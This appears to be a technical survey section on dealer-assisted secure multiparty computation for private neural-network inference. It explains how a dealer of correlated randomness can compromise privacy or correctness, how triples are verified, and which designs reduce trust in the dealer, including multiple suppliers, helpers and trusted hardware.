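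These results concern black-box constructions, and nobody has ruled out other kinds. They also allow two parties to use slow public-key operations only for the first few OTs. Ishai, Kilian and colleagues showed in *Extending Oblivious Transfers Efficiently* (2003) how to turn a small number of OTs into a very large number, with only a few hash computations for each. The theory implies that the randomness has to come from public-key cryptography, an honest majority or an outside source such as a dealer. A dealer is therefore not necessary, but it is the simplest of these options to program.

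### What correlated randomness makes possible

Two parties who hold correlated randomness can compute any function with unconditional security. Ishai and colleagues illustrate this with a test of whether two secret numbers are equal. A dealer picks a random permutation P and a random number r. It gives P to the sender and gives r and s = P(r) to the receiver. The receiver, who holds x, sends u = x + r. The sender, who holds y, returns v = P(u − y). If x = y, then u − y = r, so v = s; otherwise v differs from s.

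For example, let P(z) = 3z + 4 and r = 5, with arithmetic modulo 11, so that s = P(5) = 19 = 8. If the receiver holds 7, it sends 7 + 5 = 12 = 1. A sender who also holds 7 computes 1 − 7 = 5 and returns P(5) = 8, which matches s. A sender who holds 2 computes 1 − 2 = 10 and returns P(10) = 34 = 1, which does not match. When the numbers differ, v is equally likely to be any of the ten values other than s, so the receiver learns only that they differ. The sender gains nothing by sending a false v, because every possible reply is correct for some y, and so a false v has the same effect as choosing a different input.

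For larger computations, earlier protocols divided the function into a circuit of additions and multiplications and used up some correlated randomness at each multiplication. Their communication grew in proportion to the size of the circuit. Ishai and colleagues proved that, for any function, each party can send a number of bits proportional to the length of its own input, regardless of the circuit's size. Their protocol is perfectly secure against semi-honest parties, and a variant protects against malicious ones but has a small probability of failure.

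The drawback is the amount of storage required. In the two-party case, the dealer tabulates the function's values for all inputs, shifts the table's rows by a random r and its columns by a random s, and splits every entry into two shares, one for each party. The first party also receives r, and the second receives s. Online, the parties exchange their masked inputs, x + r and y + s, and each reads its share of the result at that position in the table. For two 8-bit inputs and a one-bit result, each party stores 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. For two 32-bit inputs, each would store 2⁶⁴ bits, or about 2.3 exabytes.

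Ishai and colleagues also give evidence that no protocol can avoid such growth for every function. If every two-party function had a protocol whose storage grew only polynomially with the input length, that would settle an old question about private information retrieval (fetching a database entry without revealing which one) in an unexpected way. Communication cannot shrink much further either, because for most functions unconditional security requires each party to send a number of bits proportional to its input length, even if the result is short.

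A table for an entire neural network would be too large to store, but inference protocols can still reduce communication for parts of the network. In the BERT-base layer from the earlier example, a matrix triple lets the two parties open 688,128 masked numbers instead of the 151 million that separate triples would require. For comparisons and lookups, function keys replace shared tables. The keys are small enough for the parties to store, but their security is not unconditional.

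### Fast arithmetic, few rounds and short proofs

With triples, the online work for a linear layer consists mostly of matrix operations, which GPUs are designed for. De Cock and colleagues' training system carried out more than 7 billion secure multiplications in 26.9 seconds on a local network, or about 260 million per second. They also found it substantially faster than SecureML, though the comparison excluded triple preparation for both systems.

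Function keys require more online computation than triples because each party must run a pseudorandom generator many times, but GPUs can evaluate many keys in parallel. Gupta and colleagues report that Sigma runs GPT-2 in 1.6 seconds and GPT-Neo in 7.4 seconds, 11 to 19 times faster than the best earlier system that used both preprocessing and GPUs. The earlier system also prepared its randomness in advance, so the gain comes from Sigma's new protocols and GPU code rather than from preprocessing itself.

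Function keys also save rounds, since one round can replace the dozens that a simple adder circuit takes. A dealer is especially attractive for protocols that use these keys because it knows both seeds and can compute the correction words inside the keys directly, which two parties cannot easily do by themselves.

A dealer also shortens security proofs. To prove a protocol secure, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, an algorithm that imitates what a corrupt party sees but has no access to the honest party's input. In a protocol with a dealer, the simulator also acts as the dealer, so it has every mask. In the equality test, it can recover a cheating sender's input from the reply v by computing y = u − P⁻¹(v). De Cock and colleagues need only a short argument for each part of their protocol, because nearly every message looks uniformly random to the party that receives it.

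Some inference protocols use a strict definition of security that covers protocols running alongside others. This definition cannot be met without some set-up assumption. A trusted initializer is one option, but public reference strings, a public-key infrastructure or tamper-proof hardware would also work.

Some designers may also regard the dealer as a mild assumption because the setup resembles a three-server system. Ishai and colleagues note that any two-party protocol with correlated randomness becomes a three-server protocol if one server generates the randomness for the other two. The resulting protocol protects against any one semi-honest server, and two large practical uses of secure computation had relied on the same assumption by 2013. This equivalence fails if the server that generates the randomness is malicious or colludes with another.

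### Who generates the randomness in each system

Some inference systems have no dealer. In SecureML, for example, the two servers generate their own triples. Chameleon (2018), which combines several kinds of secure computation, has them generated by a semi-honest third party that is active only in the offline phase. LLAMA (2022), a library of mathematical functions for secure inference, and Orca (2024), which trains and runs networks on GPUs, both use function keys from a dealer, as Sigma does.

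CrypTen, a library from Meta's AI researchers similar to the machine-learning framework PyTorch, lets users choose the *provider*, the component that supplies triples. The third-party provider is a separate server that acts as a dealer. With the first-party provider, one of the computing parties draws the triples and shares them with the others. This is convenient for testing but gives no privacy against the party that draws them. In the earlier multiplication example, the parties opened d = 163 for the secret x = 7. A party that had drawn a = 100 itself could add a to d and get 263, which is 7 modulo 256. SHAFT, a 2025 system for transformers, builds on CrypTen, so its users have the same choice.

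SecretFlow-SPU, a framework from Ant Group, runs the same machine-learning program on several protocols. Its Semi2k protocol can take triples from a first party or a third party, and the developers warn against using the first-party option in production. Neither its three-party ABY3 protocol nor its two-party Cheetah protocol needs a dealer.

| System | Who generates the correlated randomness |
|---|---|
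| SecureML (2017) | The two servers |
| Chameleon (2018) | A semi-honest third party |
| CrypTen (2021) | A separate server, or one computing party for testing |
| LLAMA (2022) | A dealer |
| SecretFlow-SPU (2023), Semi2k | A third party, or one computing party for testing |
| SecretFlow-SPU, ABY3 | The three computing parties |
| SecretFlow-SPU, Cheetah | The two computing parties |
| Orca (2024) | A dealer |
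| Sigma (2024) | A dealer |
| SHAFT (2025) | A CrypTen provider |
| Drug-scoring entry of Pentyala and colleagues (2026) | A dealer |
| FuseFSS (2026) | A dealer |

A protocol described as "two-party" may or may not use a dealer, because the term counts only the parties that compute on the data. Gupta and colleagues' abstract describes Sigma as secure two-party computation with a preprocessing phase and does not mention its dealer. The same description would fit SecureML, whose two servers do the preprocessing themselves.

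## How a dealer can break privacy or correctness

The dealer generates every mask in the computation, so it can recover the private data if it sees the masked values. The results are correct only if the dealer prepared the triples and keys properly. The parties can test the triples and keys, but they cannot test whether the dealer has leaked the masks.

### Reading the values behind the masks

Suppose two parties hold shares of the secret x = 37, and the dealer has drawn the mask a = 200 for it. Working modulo 256, the parties open x − a = 37 − 200 = 93. Adding the mask back gives 93 + 200 = 293, which is 37 modulo 256. Both parties know 93 and the dealer knows 200, so either party can recover the secret with one message from the dealer.

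If the dealer compressed the triples, that message need only contain the second party's 16-byte seed, which lets the first party compute every mask made from the two seeds.

The colluders can then read almost the whole computation, because the dealer knows the masks. The parties open masked activations at every comparison and, if the weights are secret, at every matrix product. They also open W − B for each secret weight matrix W, where B is a mask the dealer knows. The colluders can compute the final scores from the last layer's inputs and weights. If the weights are public, the parties first open masked values after the first linear layer. The colluders can unmask these values and run the rest of the network on them in the clear. They can also solve for the input if the first layer loses no information.

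*Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such a coalition fully exposes the honest party's data. Both colluders can follow the protocol exactly and pool their information afterwards, so the honest party sees nothing unusual during the run.

A dealer who can listen to the network can break privacy without colluding with any party. When the parties exchange messages to open a value over an unencrypted link, the dealer can add up the two messages itself. *Trinqet* (Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system for counting triangles in a graph whose owners each hold a part. An owner with input x sends x − r to the servers, where r is a mask from the dealer. The paper mentions encrypting this message to hide it from the dealer, but describes the encryption as optional. Without it, a dealer with access to the line can add r back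 and recover x.

The same problem arises if the dealer sees the opened values while performing another task. In the hardware design of Xue and colleagues, a protected module both deals the masks and checks the openings, so, as they acknowledge, function keys hide nothing from the module.

### Copies that outlive the query

Collusion can happen after the query has run. If one party keeps a log of the opened values and the dealer's seeds leak from a backup five years later, anyone who has both can read the old queries.

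Such a log is small. In the drug-scoring entry described earlier, each comparison starts with one opened number of 8 bytes, and a prediction takes 12,624 comparisons, so the log comes to about 101 KB per drug, or 10 GB for a library of 100,000. If the dealer expanded all the masks from two seeds, the seeds needed to unmask the log total only 32 bytes.

Without a dealer, an honest server can protect past queries by deleting its shares and its own random values, since the other server's records are then useless unless somebody breaks the underlying cryptography. With a dealer, this deletion is not enough, because the other server may have logged the opened values and the dealer may have kept the masks. The honest server cannot verify that either has deleted anything. Encrypting the link keeps out eavesdroppers but does not stop a party from logging what it receives. If somebody steals these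 records years later, the protocol cannot detect the theft because it has already finished.

### Wrong triples and wrong keys

A dealer can also make the product wrong without seeing any message, by handing out a triple in which c = ab + δ instead of ab. The parties compute c + db + ea + de as usual and get xy + δ. In the earlier example with x = 7 and y = 11, a dealer who adds 20 to c makes the product 97 instead of 77. The shares look as random as before, so neither party can see the error.

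The dealer can choose the location and size of the error, even though it does not know the product. In the last layer of a classifier, it can raise the score of one class. With 12 fractional bits in each input, a product has 24 fractional bits before truncation, so adding 10 × 2²⁴ to one entry of C raises the corresponding score by 10. If the scores go into a softmax, this multiplies the odds of that class by about 22,000.

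A dealer can tamper with function keys in a similar way. A comparison key with the wrong threshold makes a ReLU switch at the wrong value, and a lookup key for the wrong position returns the wrong table entry. The client might notice an absurd prediction, but it has no correct output to check a plausible one against.

### Errors that reveal a secret

A wrong result can also leak data if somebody reacts to it. Suppose a network ends by testing whether the product x is negative, and the dealer has put an error of δ = 10 into the triple. The parties then test x + 10, which gives the wrong answer if x lies between −10 and −1, or if x is one of the few values at the very top of the range that wrap round. If the client rejects wrong answers, anyone who hears of a rejection learns that x almost certainly lies between −10 and −1.

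This is called a *selective failure*. *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* (Brüggemann and Schneider, 2026) defines it as an attack in which a malicious party makes the protocol abort or continue depending on the other parties' private data. The dealer can easily detect an abort, because the parties ask it for fresh material. If they run the same input repeatedly, the dealer can vary δ and halve the range of possible values each time. Seven runs are enough to find an integer between −128 and −1.

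A shifted key has the same effect. In the earlier ReLU example, the mask and the comparison key's threshold were both 100. If the dealer sets the threshold to 110, the parties open the secret 5 as 105, which is below the threshold, so the ReLU returns 0 instead of 5. The secret 20 opens as 120, so the ReLU still correctly returns 20.

A check on the final output can therefore create a leak. Checks that always catch the cheater can also leak if they come too late. Brüggemann and Schneider attacked three protocols, Trident, Fantastic Four and Quad, in which three or four computing parties postpone their consistency checks and run them in a batch. A cheater sends an honest party a false value, and the honest party computes with it. During the later checks, the cheater receives both a correct and a corrupted version of the same message, and the difference reveals values inside the computation.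 MP-SPDZ, a popular software framework, had inherited the flaw from Fantastic Four. Brüggemann and Schneider list a release that fixes it.

### Masks used twice

A dealer may repeat masks by accident, for example if its operator restores the machine from a backup and the random number generator resumes from an old state. Either party can then learn the difference between two secrets hidden by the same mask, as in the earlier ReLU example.

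If the dealer masks two secrets with the same values, an attacker who knows one secret can work out the other by subtraction. For example, a dishonest server could pose as a client and submit its own input. If the dealer reuses the masks from an earlier client's input, the server can recover that client's input.

A party can catch simple repetitions by keeping a fingerprint of everything the dealer sends. But a malicious dealer can split the same mask differently each time, for example splitting 200 into 30 + 170 and later into 90 + 110. Each party then sees two unrelated numbers, so neither can detect the repetition alone.

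Xue and colleagues guard against reuse of random values with a ledger inside the protected module that labels each value by session, gate and purpose. Any failure invalidates the current batch of work. An attacker who could reset the ledger to an earlier state would bypass this protection. Their guarantee does not cover this attack unless the module has access to a trusted counter that only counts upwards.

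### Predictable numbers and missed deliveries

An honest dealer with a bad random number generator can be as dangerous as a dishonest one. Suppose the dealer starts its generator from the current time in milliseconds and uses the output as both parties' seeds. A day has only 86.4 million milliseconds, so a party that knows the date can try them all on a laptop until the generator reproduces its own seed. It then also has the other party's seed and can compute every mask. The numbers would pass ordinary statistical tests, so the honest party would have no warning.

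If the dealer stops delivering, the parties notice at once and no secret leaks. However, they cannot continue for long, because one query to BERT-base uses about 17 GB of material per party, which makes a large reserve expensive. The dealer can also choose which customers to cut off. Xue and colleagues state that their design does not prevent denial of service. The greater risk may be that operators respond by letting one party generate the triples or by reusing old material, either of which would breach privacy.

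### Spending one triple to test another

The parties can detect wrong triples before using them. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues (2012), in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, describe a check in which the parties *sacrifice* one triple to test another. They want to use (a, b, c) and give up (f, g, h) for the test. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. Allow for an error in each triple, so that

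c = ab + δ and h = fg + ε.

Once they have received both triples, the parties draw a random public number t and open

ρ = ta − f and σ = b − g.

They then compute the following number on their shares and open it:

w = tc − h − σf − ρg − σρ.

Since ta = ρ + f and b = σ + g,

tab = (ρ + f)(σ + g) = σρ + ρg + σf + fg.

Substituting this into w cancels everything except the errors:

w = tδ − ε.

If both triples are correct, w is 0. If δ is not 0, w is 0 only when t equals ε/δ, which happens with probability 1/p, or about one in 18 quintillion for a 64-bit prime.

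As a small example, let p = 101, a = 5, b = 7, f = 3, g = 4 and t = 10. The parties open ρ = 50 − 3 = 47 and σ = 7 − 4 = 3. With the correct products c = 35 and h = 12,

w = 350 − 12 − 9 − 188 − 141 = 0.

If the dealer supplies c = 36 instead, w is 10, and the parties reject the triple.

The opened values reveal nothing about a and b, because f and g mask them. The parties must discard the second triple afterwards, since its masks have been used. The test also avoids selective failures, because its outcome depends on t and the dealer's errors, not on the client's data.

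The parties must draw t themselves, because a dealer who supplied it would know it in advance and could set ε = tδ, so that every wrong triple passed the check. Each party can commit to a random number before any party reveals its own, and they can use the sum as t. One t is enough for a whole batch of triples. In the protocol of Damgård and colleagues, t comes from the offline phase, which is safe because the parties run that phase jointly. According to *SoK: Demystifying the Multiverse of MPC Protocols* (2025), the parties can run the check either in the offline phase or after evaluating the circuit.

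Most inference protocols work modulo 2ᵏ, where the check is much weaker. Modulo 256, a dealer can choose δ = 128 and ε = 0. Then tδ is 0 for every even t, and the wrong triple passes half the time. *Pika* (Wagh, 2022) describes the underlying problem, which is that the nonzero expression 2ᵏ⁻¹ · x is zero modulo 2ᵏ for every even x.

*SPDZ2k*, by Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (2018), fixes this by adding s extra bits and checking modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ. An error δ affects the result only if it is not a multiple of 2ᵏ. In that case, at most one s-bit value of t makes tδ equal to ε modulo 2ᵏ⁺ˢ, so the dealer escapes detection with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. With k = 64 and s = 40, the numbers grow to 104 bits, and the chance of escape is below one in a trillion.

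For triples of single bits, p is 2, and one test would again miss half the errors. In *Committed MPC* (2018), the parties open a few triples to check them directly. They sort the rest into buckets and sacrifice some triples in each bucket to test another.

Function keys need a different test. *Lightweight, Maliciously Secure Verifiable Function Secret Sharing* (2021) presents one for point functions that uses only fast symmetric-key operations. It checks that the keys are well formed, but well-formed keys can still encode the wrong point, so the parties must also check that the hidden point matches the mask. Authentication tags expose parties who lie when opening values, but they do not expose a dealer who issues the tags, because that dealer can put a valid tag on a wrong triple.

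None of these tests detects collusion or a leaked seed. If the dealer has given the masks to one of the parties, the triples are still correct and pass. Triples with repeated or predictable masks also pass.

### Counting the coalitions

Adding a dealer to a two-server protocol creates new pairs of machines that can break privacy together. Users of these protocols already assume that the two servers do not collude, so extending this assumption to the dealer may seem a small step. Ma and colleagues, for instance, assume two non-colluding servers and add what they call a conceptual dealer. The dealer never receives any data, so an attacker who breaks into it alone and cannot see the traffic learns nothing about the data.

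In client–server inference, the client wants to hide its data from the model owner, and the model owner wants to hide its weights from the client. Without a dealer, these are the only two parties, and if they colluded they would only pool secrets they already own. A dealer can collude with the client to recover the weights, or with the model owner to recover the client's data. The client's privacy therefore depends entirely on the dealer refusing to collude with the model owner.

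In two-server inference, the two servers can read everything if they collude. Adding a dealer raises the number of pairs that can break privacy by colluding from one to three, since the dealer can collude with either server.

| Arrangement | Pairs that can break privacy | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Client and model owner | None | 0 |
| Client and model owner, with a dealer | Client and dealer; model owner and dealer | 2 |
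| Two servers | The two servers | 1 |
| Two servers, with a dealer | The two servers; either server and the dealer | 3 |
| Three computing servers, one corruption tolerated | Any two of the three | 3 |

If each operator has an independent 5% chance of turning dishonest while the data are still sensitive, the chance that both servers in a two-server system do so is 0.25%. Adding a dealer makes three operators, and the chance that at least two of them turn dishonest is 0.725%, almost three times as high. In client–server inference with a dishonest model owner, adding a dealer raises the risk to the client from zero to 5%.

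By this count, two servers with a dealer need as much trust as three computing servers of which one may be corrupt. Sadia and Roy Chowdhury define their threat model in much the same way, allowing either the dealer or one server to be malicious in the offline phase. The servers verify what the dealer supplies. Most dealer-based inference systems assume a semi-honest dealer and skip this verification, so a malicious dealer can falsify their results. Some three-party protocols, though, detect cheating by any one machine. The dealer's advantage is that it can go offline after delivering its material, while a third computing server has to take part in every query.

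The 5% example also depends on the operators being independent. If the model owner runs the dealer on its own cloud account, one company already controls both members of the harmful pair. A neutral dealer may be hard to find. Xing and colleagues give the example of two military organisations that want to know whether their satellites will collide without revealing their orbits, and it is hard to think of a third party that both would trust. Splitting the role among several dealers would reduce dependence on any one of them.

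Some papers use a dealer only as a placeholder. Damgård and colleagues describe a design method in which cryptographers first assume a dealer and then replace it with a protocol that the parties run themselves. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) presents a client–server system built on CrypTen, which assumes a third-party dealer. The paper notes that the client and server could generate the triples themselves with existing protocols. This would remove both harmful coalitions, but the client and server would have to do the dealer's work for every query.

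## Keeping a dealer but trusting it less

Designers can keep much of a dealer's speed without relying on a single outsider. They can split the dealer's work among several suppliers, give it to the client, have a helper assist parties who may cheat, or build the dealer into a protected chip. All four still fail if certain machines collude or break.

### Why two dealers' triples do not add up

With two dealers, the parties could try adding up what each one sends. This works for simple masks. If each dealer shares a random number between the parties, the sum is a mask that neither dealer knows. It does not work for triples. Suppose the first dealer supplies shares of a₁, b₁ and c₁ = a₁b₁, and the second supplies shares of a₂, b₂ and c₂ = a₂b₂. The product of the sums is

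(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂.

The parties hold shares of c₁ + c₂, which lacks the cross terms a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. If the dealers choose the triples (3, 4, 12) and (5, 6, 30), the sums are 8 and 10, whose product is 80, but 12 + 30 is 42. The missing 38 is 3 × 6 + 5 × 4. Each of these products combines one number from each dealer, and neither dealer knows the other's numbers.

Two dealers cannot solve this problem with unconditional security. If a protocol stayed secure even when one party colluded with one dealer, Alice could run the first dealer on her own machine and Bob could run the second on his. The protocol would still protect each from the other, so they could compute an AND with unconditional security and no outside help, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any number of dealers if half of them may collude with a party. The parties therefore need either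 an honest majority of dealers or public-key cryptography.

### Three suppliers that never meet

Beaver's commodity model is an example of the first option. The parties buy correlated randomness from several independent suppliers. Three suppliers are enough if at most one is corrupt and everyone, including the corrupt supplier, follows the protocol.

Each supplier gives Alice a random number u and Bob a random number v, then splits the product uv into two shares and gives them one each. The table shows an example modulo 101.

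| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's number u | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Bob's number v | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Product uv | 40 | 84 | 100 |
| Alice's share of the product | 15 | 50 | 60 |
| Bob's share of the product | 25 | 34 | 40 |

Alice draws a straight line A through her first two numbers, so that A(1) = 4 and A(2) = 7. This gives A(z) = 3z + 1. Bob's line through 10 and 12 is B(z) = 2z + 8. Their new secret numbers are the values at zero, A(0) = 1 and B(0) = 8, and they want shares of the product A(0)B(0).

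They already hold shares of A(z)B(z) at z = 1 and z = 2. At z = 3, the lines give 10 and 14, but the third supplier's numbers are 20 and 5. Alice therefore sends e = 10 − 20 = 91, and Bob sends f = 14 − 5 = 9. Since

A(3)B(3) = u₃v₃ + u₃f + eB(3),

Alice adds 20 × 9 to her third share and gets 38, and Bob adds 91 × 14 to his and gets 1. The product of two lines is a quadratic P, and three points determine its value at zero:

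P(0) = 3P(1) − 3P(2) + P(3).

Working modulo 101, Alice applies this formula to her shares and gets 45 − 150 + 38 = 34. Bob gets 75 − 102 + 1 = 75. Their results add up to 109, which reduces to the expected 8.

If Bob colludes with one supplier, he learns one point on Alice's line. Any value of A(0) is still possible, because a line through one point can have any slope. With a second supplier's help, he would know the whole line. The arithmetic has to be modulo a prime, because modulo 2ᵏ the second supplier could tell from u₂ whether A(0) = 2u₁ − u₂ is odd, since 2u₁ is always even.

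The result is a shared product of one number known to Alice and one known to Bob, like the middle terms x₀y₁ and x₁y₀ of a secret multiplication. Two such products make a Beaver triple. If the suppliers compress their material with seeds, they send six numbers per triple, compared with one for a single dealer, and the parties exchange four more.

To protect against malicious suppliers, the parties must also check the product. Each party reveals its curve's value at a random point chosen by the other, along with its share of the product at that point, and they test whether the product is correct. To keep the result hidden despite this disclosure, they need parabolas instead of lines, and to tolerate one corrupt supplier, they need five suppliers instead of three. The method supplies only products, so the parties still need another source for function keys.

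### Dealers as a separate group

The suppliers can also run a secure computation among themselves and deliver finished triples. In *TaaS* ("triples as a service"), Smart and Tanguy (2019) propose that the computing parties pick some suppliers from a larger set of cloud services when they start a computation. The parties and the suppliers then need only one round of communication, which they log on a public ledger. The suppliers may use a different secret-sharing scheme from the computing parties, so the protocol converts between the two kinds of shares.

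*FANNG-MPC* (Aaraj, Aly and colleagues, 2025) builds this arrangement into a neural network framework that protects against malicious parties. A group of dealers uses homomorphic encryption to generate triples for single products, matrix products and convolutions. Each dealer holds a share of every number, and the dealers must together pass the numbers to a client and a model owner without anyone seeing them.

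To do this, each dealer expands a random key into a pad, sends its share minus the pad to the model owner, and sends the key to the client. The model owner adds up these differences, and the client expands the keys and adds up the pads. Suppose three dealers hold 20, 50 and 40 as shares of 9 modulo 101, and their pads are 7, 30 and 90. The model owner receives 13, 20 and 51, which add up to 84. The client's pads add up to 26 modulo 101, and 84 + 26 = 110, which is 9 modulo 101. The same keys produce pads for later values, so each dealer sends one full-length number per value instead of two.

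The numbers also carry authentication tags made with a secret key, of which the client and the model owner each hold a share. If two clients had the same tag key, one of them could collude with the model owner to reconstruct it and then forge tags in the other's computations. Aaraj and colleagues therefore recommend a separate key for each client who distrusts the others, so the dealers cannot prepare one common stock of numbers for all clients.

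Converting the material for one prediction by LeNet, a small image classifier, took 13.4 seconds over a local network with three dealers. A batch of 100 took 595 seconds, or about 6 seconds per prediction. These measured times do not include generating the triples. Most of the overhead came from the messaging and database software.

In this design, privacy holds as long as one dealer is honest. In the earlier example, the model owner was already dishonest and a single dealer had a 5% chance of turning dishonest, so the client's risk was 5%. With three independent dealers who must all collude to break privacy, the risk falls to 0.0125%. With three commodity suppliers, any two of whom can break privacy, it is 0.725%. But independence may be hard to achieve. One of the network settings that Aaraj and colleagues tested is meant for dealers in the same data centre, where a single operator might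 have physical access to all of them.

The stronger guarantee also requires the resource-intensive cryptography that a dealer was supposed to avoid. The dealers must solve the same problem as two parties without a dealer, and they use the same tools. The client and the model owner avoid this work only because the dealers do it for them. If each of them ran one of the dealers, the arrangement would amount to a protocol with no outside dealer.

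### The client as its own dealer

A client can safely deal the randomness if the masks protect only its own data. In Lam (2024), a phone or laptop runs a neural network locally but has to look up embeddings (rows of numbers that represent items such as words or products) in a table too large to store on the device. Two servers each hold the whole table. The client creates a pair of DPF keys for the row it wants and sends one key to each server. Each server evaluates its key at every row number, multiplies each row by the result for that row, and returns the sum. The client adds the two sums to get the row it wanted.

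The servers cannot tell which row the client wanted unless they collude. The client gains nothing by knowing both keys, because they hide only its own choice. However, a cheating client can create a faulty pair of keys that returns a combination of several rows. Xue and colleagues point out that verifiable function keys can detect this.

The same reasoning applies to inference if both servers know the model's weights and only the client's input is secret. But the client must then upload about 34 GB of keys for one BERT-base query, which takes 45 minutes at 100 megabits per second. If the weights are public, the client would do better to run the network itself. In the drug-scoring example, the dealer makes 12,624 comparison keys per drug, each with 63 levels. At eight cipher operations per level, that is about 6.4 million operations, while the network itself takes 2.6 million multiply-and-add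 steps.

A malicious client could also use false keys to extract weights that the servers hold but the client should not learn. It could replace the ReLU keys with keys that set one activation to 1 and all others to 0, whatever the servers compute. The last layer would then return one column of its weight matrix, plus a constant, and the client could repeat this for every column. Checking that the keys are well formed would not catch this attack, because they would be valid keys for the wrong function.

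If the weights are secret-shared between the servers, a client that acts as the dealer can recover the weights with one server's help, even if the client follows the protocol. The servers open W − B for each weight matrix W, so one of them can send W − B to the client, which dealt the mask B and can add it back. For a 768 × 768 layer, the server sends only 4.7 MB.

Making the client the dealer removes an outside organisation but gives the client a reason to bribe a server, because what the client knows as dealer would let the two of them work out the model's weights. Without that knowledge, they would hold only one random-looking share of each weight. If the model owner is the dealer instead, it can collude with a server in the same way to read the client's input.

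### A helper for parties who may cheat

Another approach keeps one semi-honest helper but does not assume that the computing parties follow the protocol. *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) allows all but one of the n computing parties to be malicious. The helper has no input and receives no output, but it must follow the protocol and not collude with anyone.

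The helper knows the mask on every value in the computation and must never see a masked value. Suppose the parties want to multiply x by y. They all know X = x + r and Y = y + s, and they hold shares of the masks r and s. To hide the product behind a new mask t, they compute

xy + t = XY − Xs − Yr + rs + t.

The parties hold shares of everything on the right except rs. Without the helper, they would need resource-intensive cryptography to get shares of rs. The helper knows both r and s, so it multiplies them and gives the parties shares of the product, with authentication tags. Asterisk, an earlier protocol with this type of helper, also guarantees that either all parties get the output or none do. Without a helper, a cheating majority could take the output and stop the others from getting it.

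In Asterisk, preparing one multiplication takes three numbers and two rounds. Wang and colleagues reduce this to two numbers and one round by using rs itself as the new mask t. As they describe it, this shortcut appears to be unsafe, because the new mask depends on the old ones. Suppose x = 7, r = 3, y = 11 and s = 5. Everyone sees Y = 16 and xy + rs = 92. A party that supplied x knows 7 and 3, and it knows that s = 16 − y, so it can write

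92 = 7y + 3(16 − y) = 48 + 4y

and conclude that y is 11. If x is a client's input and y is a weight, the client has just learned the weight. Asterisk avoids this by drawing a fresh t for every product.

Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups over MD-SONIC of 2.4 to 25.7 times on a local network and 1.3 to 9.5 times on a wide-area network. However, the two systems make different trust assumptions, since MD-SONIC is designed for malicious parties and uses no helper. Wang and colleagues' system also replaces activation functions with sixth-degree polynomials, so not all of the gain comes from the helper.

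A helper of this kind lets users trust the computing parties less, but they have to trust the helper as much as they would an ordinary semi-honest dealer.

### Building the dealer into hardware

A chip can act as the dealer if its owner cannot read or change what happens inside it. Many processors have a protected area of this kind, called a *trusted execution environment*. The chip can prove to a remote party which code or circuit it contains, usually with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. This proof, called *attestation*, lets a server rely on a dealer inside another company's machine, provided that the server trusts the manufacturer and the chip withstands attack.

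*Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues) describes Otak, a system for two semi-honest servers that needs trusted hardware only in the offline phase. The hardware generates function keys, while the servers use cryptography to create their multiplication triples outside it. The hardware has to run fewer than 1,300 lines of code, 15 to 29 times less than in earlier systems that relied on trusted hardware.

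Otak also avoids relying on one manufacturer. Each server has protected hardware from three vendors, and the devices generate the keys through a three-party protocol. An attacker who controls one server's ordinary machines and breaks one vendor's hardware at both servers still does not learn the keys. The prototype ran on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Computing and network use cost 5.4 to 385 times less than in earlier two-server systems that used only cryptography.

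Later designs aim to avoid sending keys, because sending them takes longer than generating them. Ma and colleagues generated 13.7 GB of keys for a BERT-base query in 1.08 seconds on recent GPUs. Sending them over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second link would take nearly 12 seconds.

The *distributed function accelerator* (DFA), which Xue and colleagues build on, puts a small dealer module next to the cache of each server's GPU. The two modules attest to each other and agree on a secret key that is never exposed to their host computers. For each function key, both modules combine the secret key with a counter to derive the same random values, including the mask, so they can compute the same correction words without communicating. Each module evaluates only its own server's function key and uses each correction word as soon as it computes it, so nobody has to send or store the function keys.

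For BERT-base, this reduces offline transfers from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB, and the time per query on a local network from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds. The accelerator's throughput comes from a GPU simulator, not a finished chip. The times also include sending the keys. At one gigabyte per second, the rate Xue and colleagues use in their own comparison, sending 17.1 GB would take about 17 of the 18.8 seconds. If the server received its keys overnight, most of this speedup would disappear.

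### When the module sees everything

The accelerator relies on both host computers behaving honestly. Xue and colleagues designed its successor, VIGOR-DFA, for the case in which one host is malicious. They observe that attestation proves what runs inside the module but not that the GPU outside it used the results correctly. VIGOR-DFA's modules therefore attach authentication tags to every secret value and check the GPU's work before releasing an output.

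The order of these checks matters because the host can rewrite its own memory at any time. If the module checked a buffer and then read it again, the host could swap the contents in between. The module therefore first makes a copy the host cannot change, then draws the random challenge for the check, and computes using only that copy.

Xue and colleagues estimate that a BERT-base query takes 3.83 seconds with VIGOR-DFA, 2.7 times as long as with the original accelerator. If a dealer supplied authenticated keys from outside, it would have to send 37.6 GB, and the query would take 43.9 seconds. VIGOR-DFA is therefore 11.4 times as fast as this alternative, but only 1.6 times as fast if the time for sending the keys is excluded. All these timings come from a performance model calibrated on the accelerator, whose own throughput was simulated. The tests of VIGOR-DFA's logic show that its functions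 work as specified, but they don't measure how fast a finished chip would be.

Function keys may also be unnecessary inside such a module, since it can unmask every opened value and could apply the function directly. Xue and colleagues modelled this approach at 3.82 seconds per query, slightly less than with function keys. They kept the keys partly for compatibility with existing software and partly so that the module holds input-dependent data only briefly.

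*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) presents STAMP, a system based on direct evaluation. Three parties run the linear layers on secret shares, and each has a small security chip that handles comparisons and other non-linear steps. The chips are slow, but the non-linear steps need little computation once the data are in the clear. In AlexNet, an image classifier, linear operations take 85% of the time in ordinary inference but only 5% in secure inference.

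STAMP was 4 to 63 times faster than two earlier systems, Falcon and AriaNN, on a wide-area network with GPUs and semi-honest parties. It assumes that at most one of the three parties is malicious and that all the chips remain secure. Unlike Otak's hardware, the chips take part in every query and handle data derived from the input.

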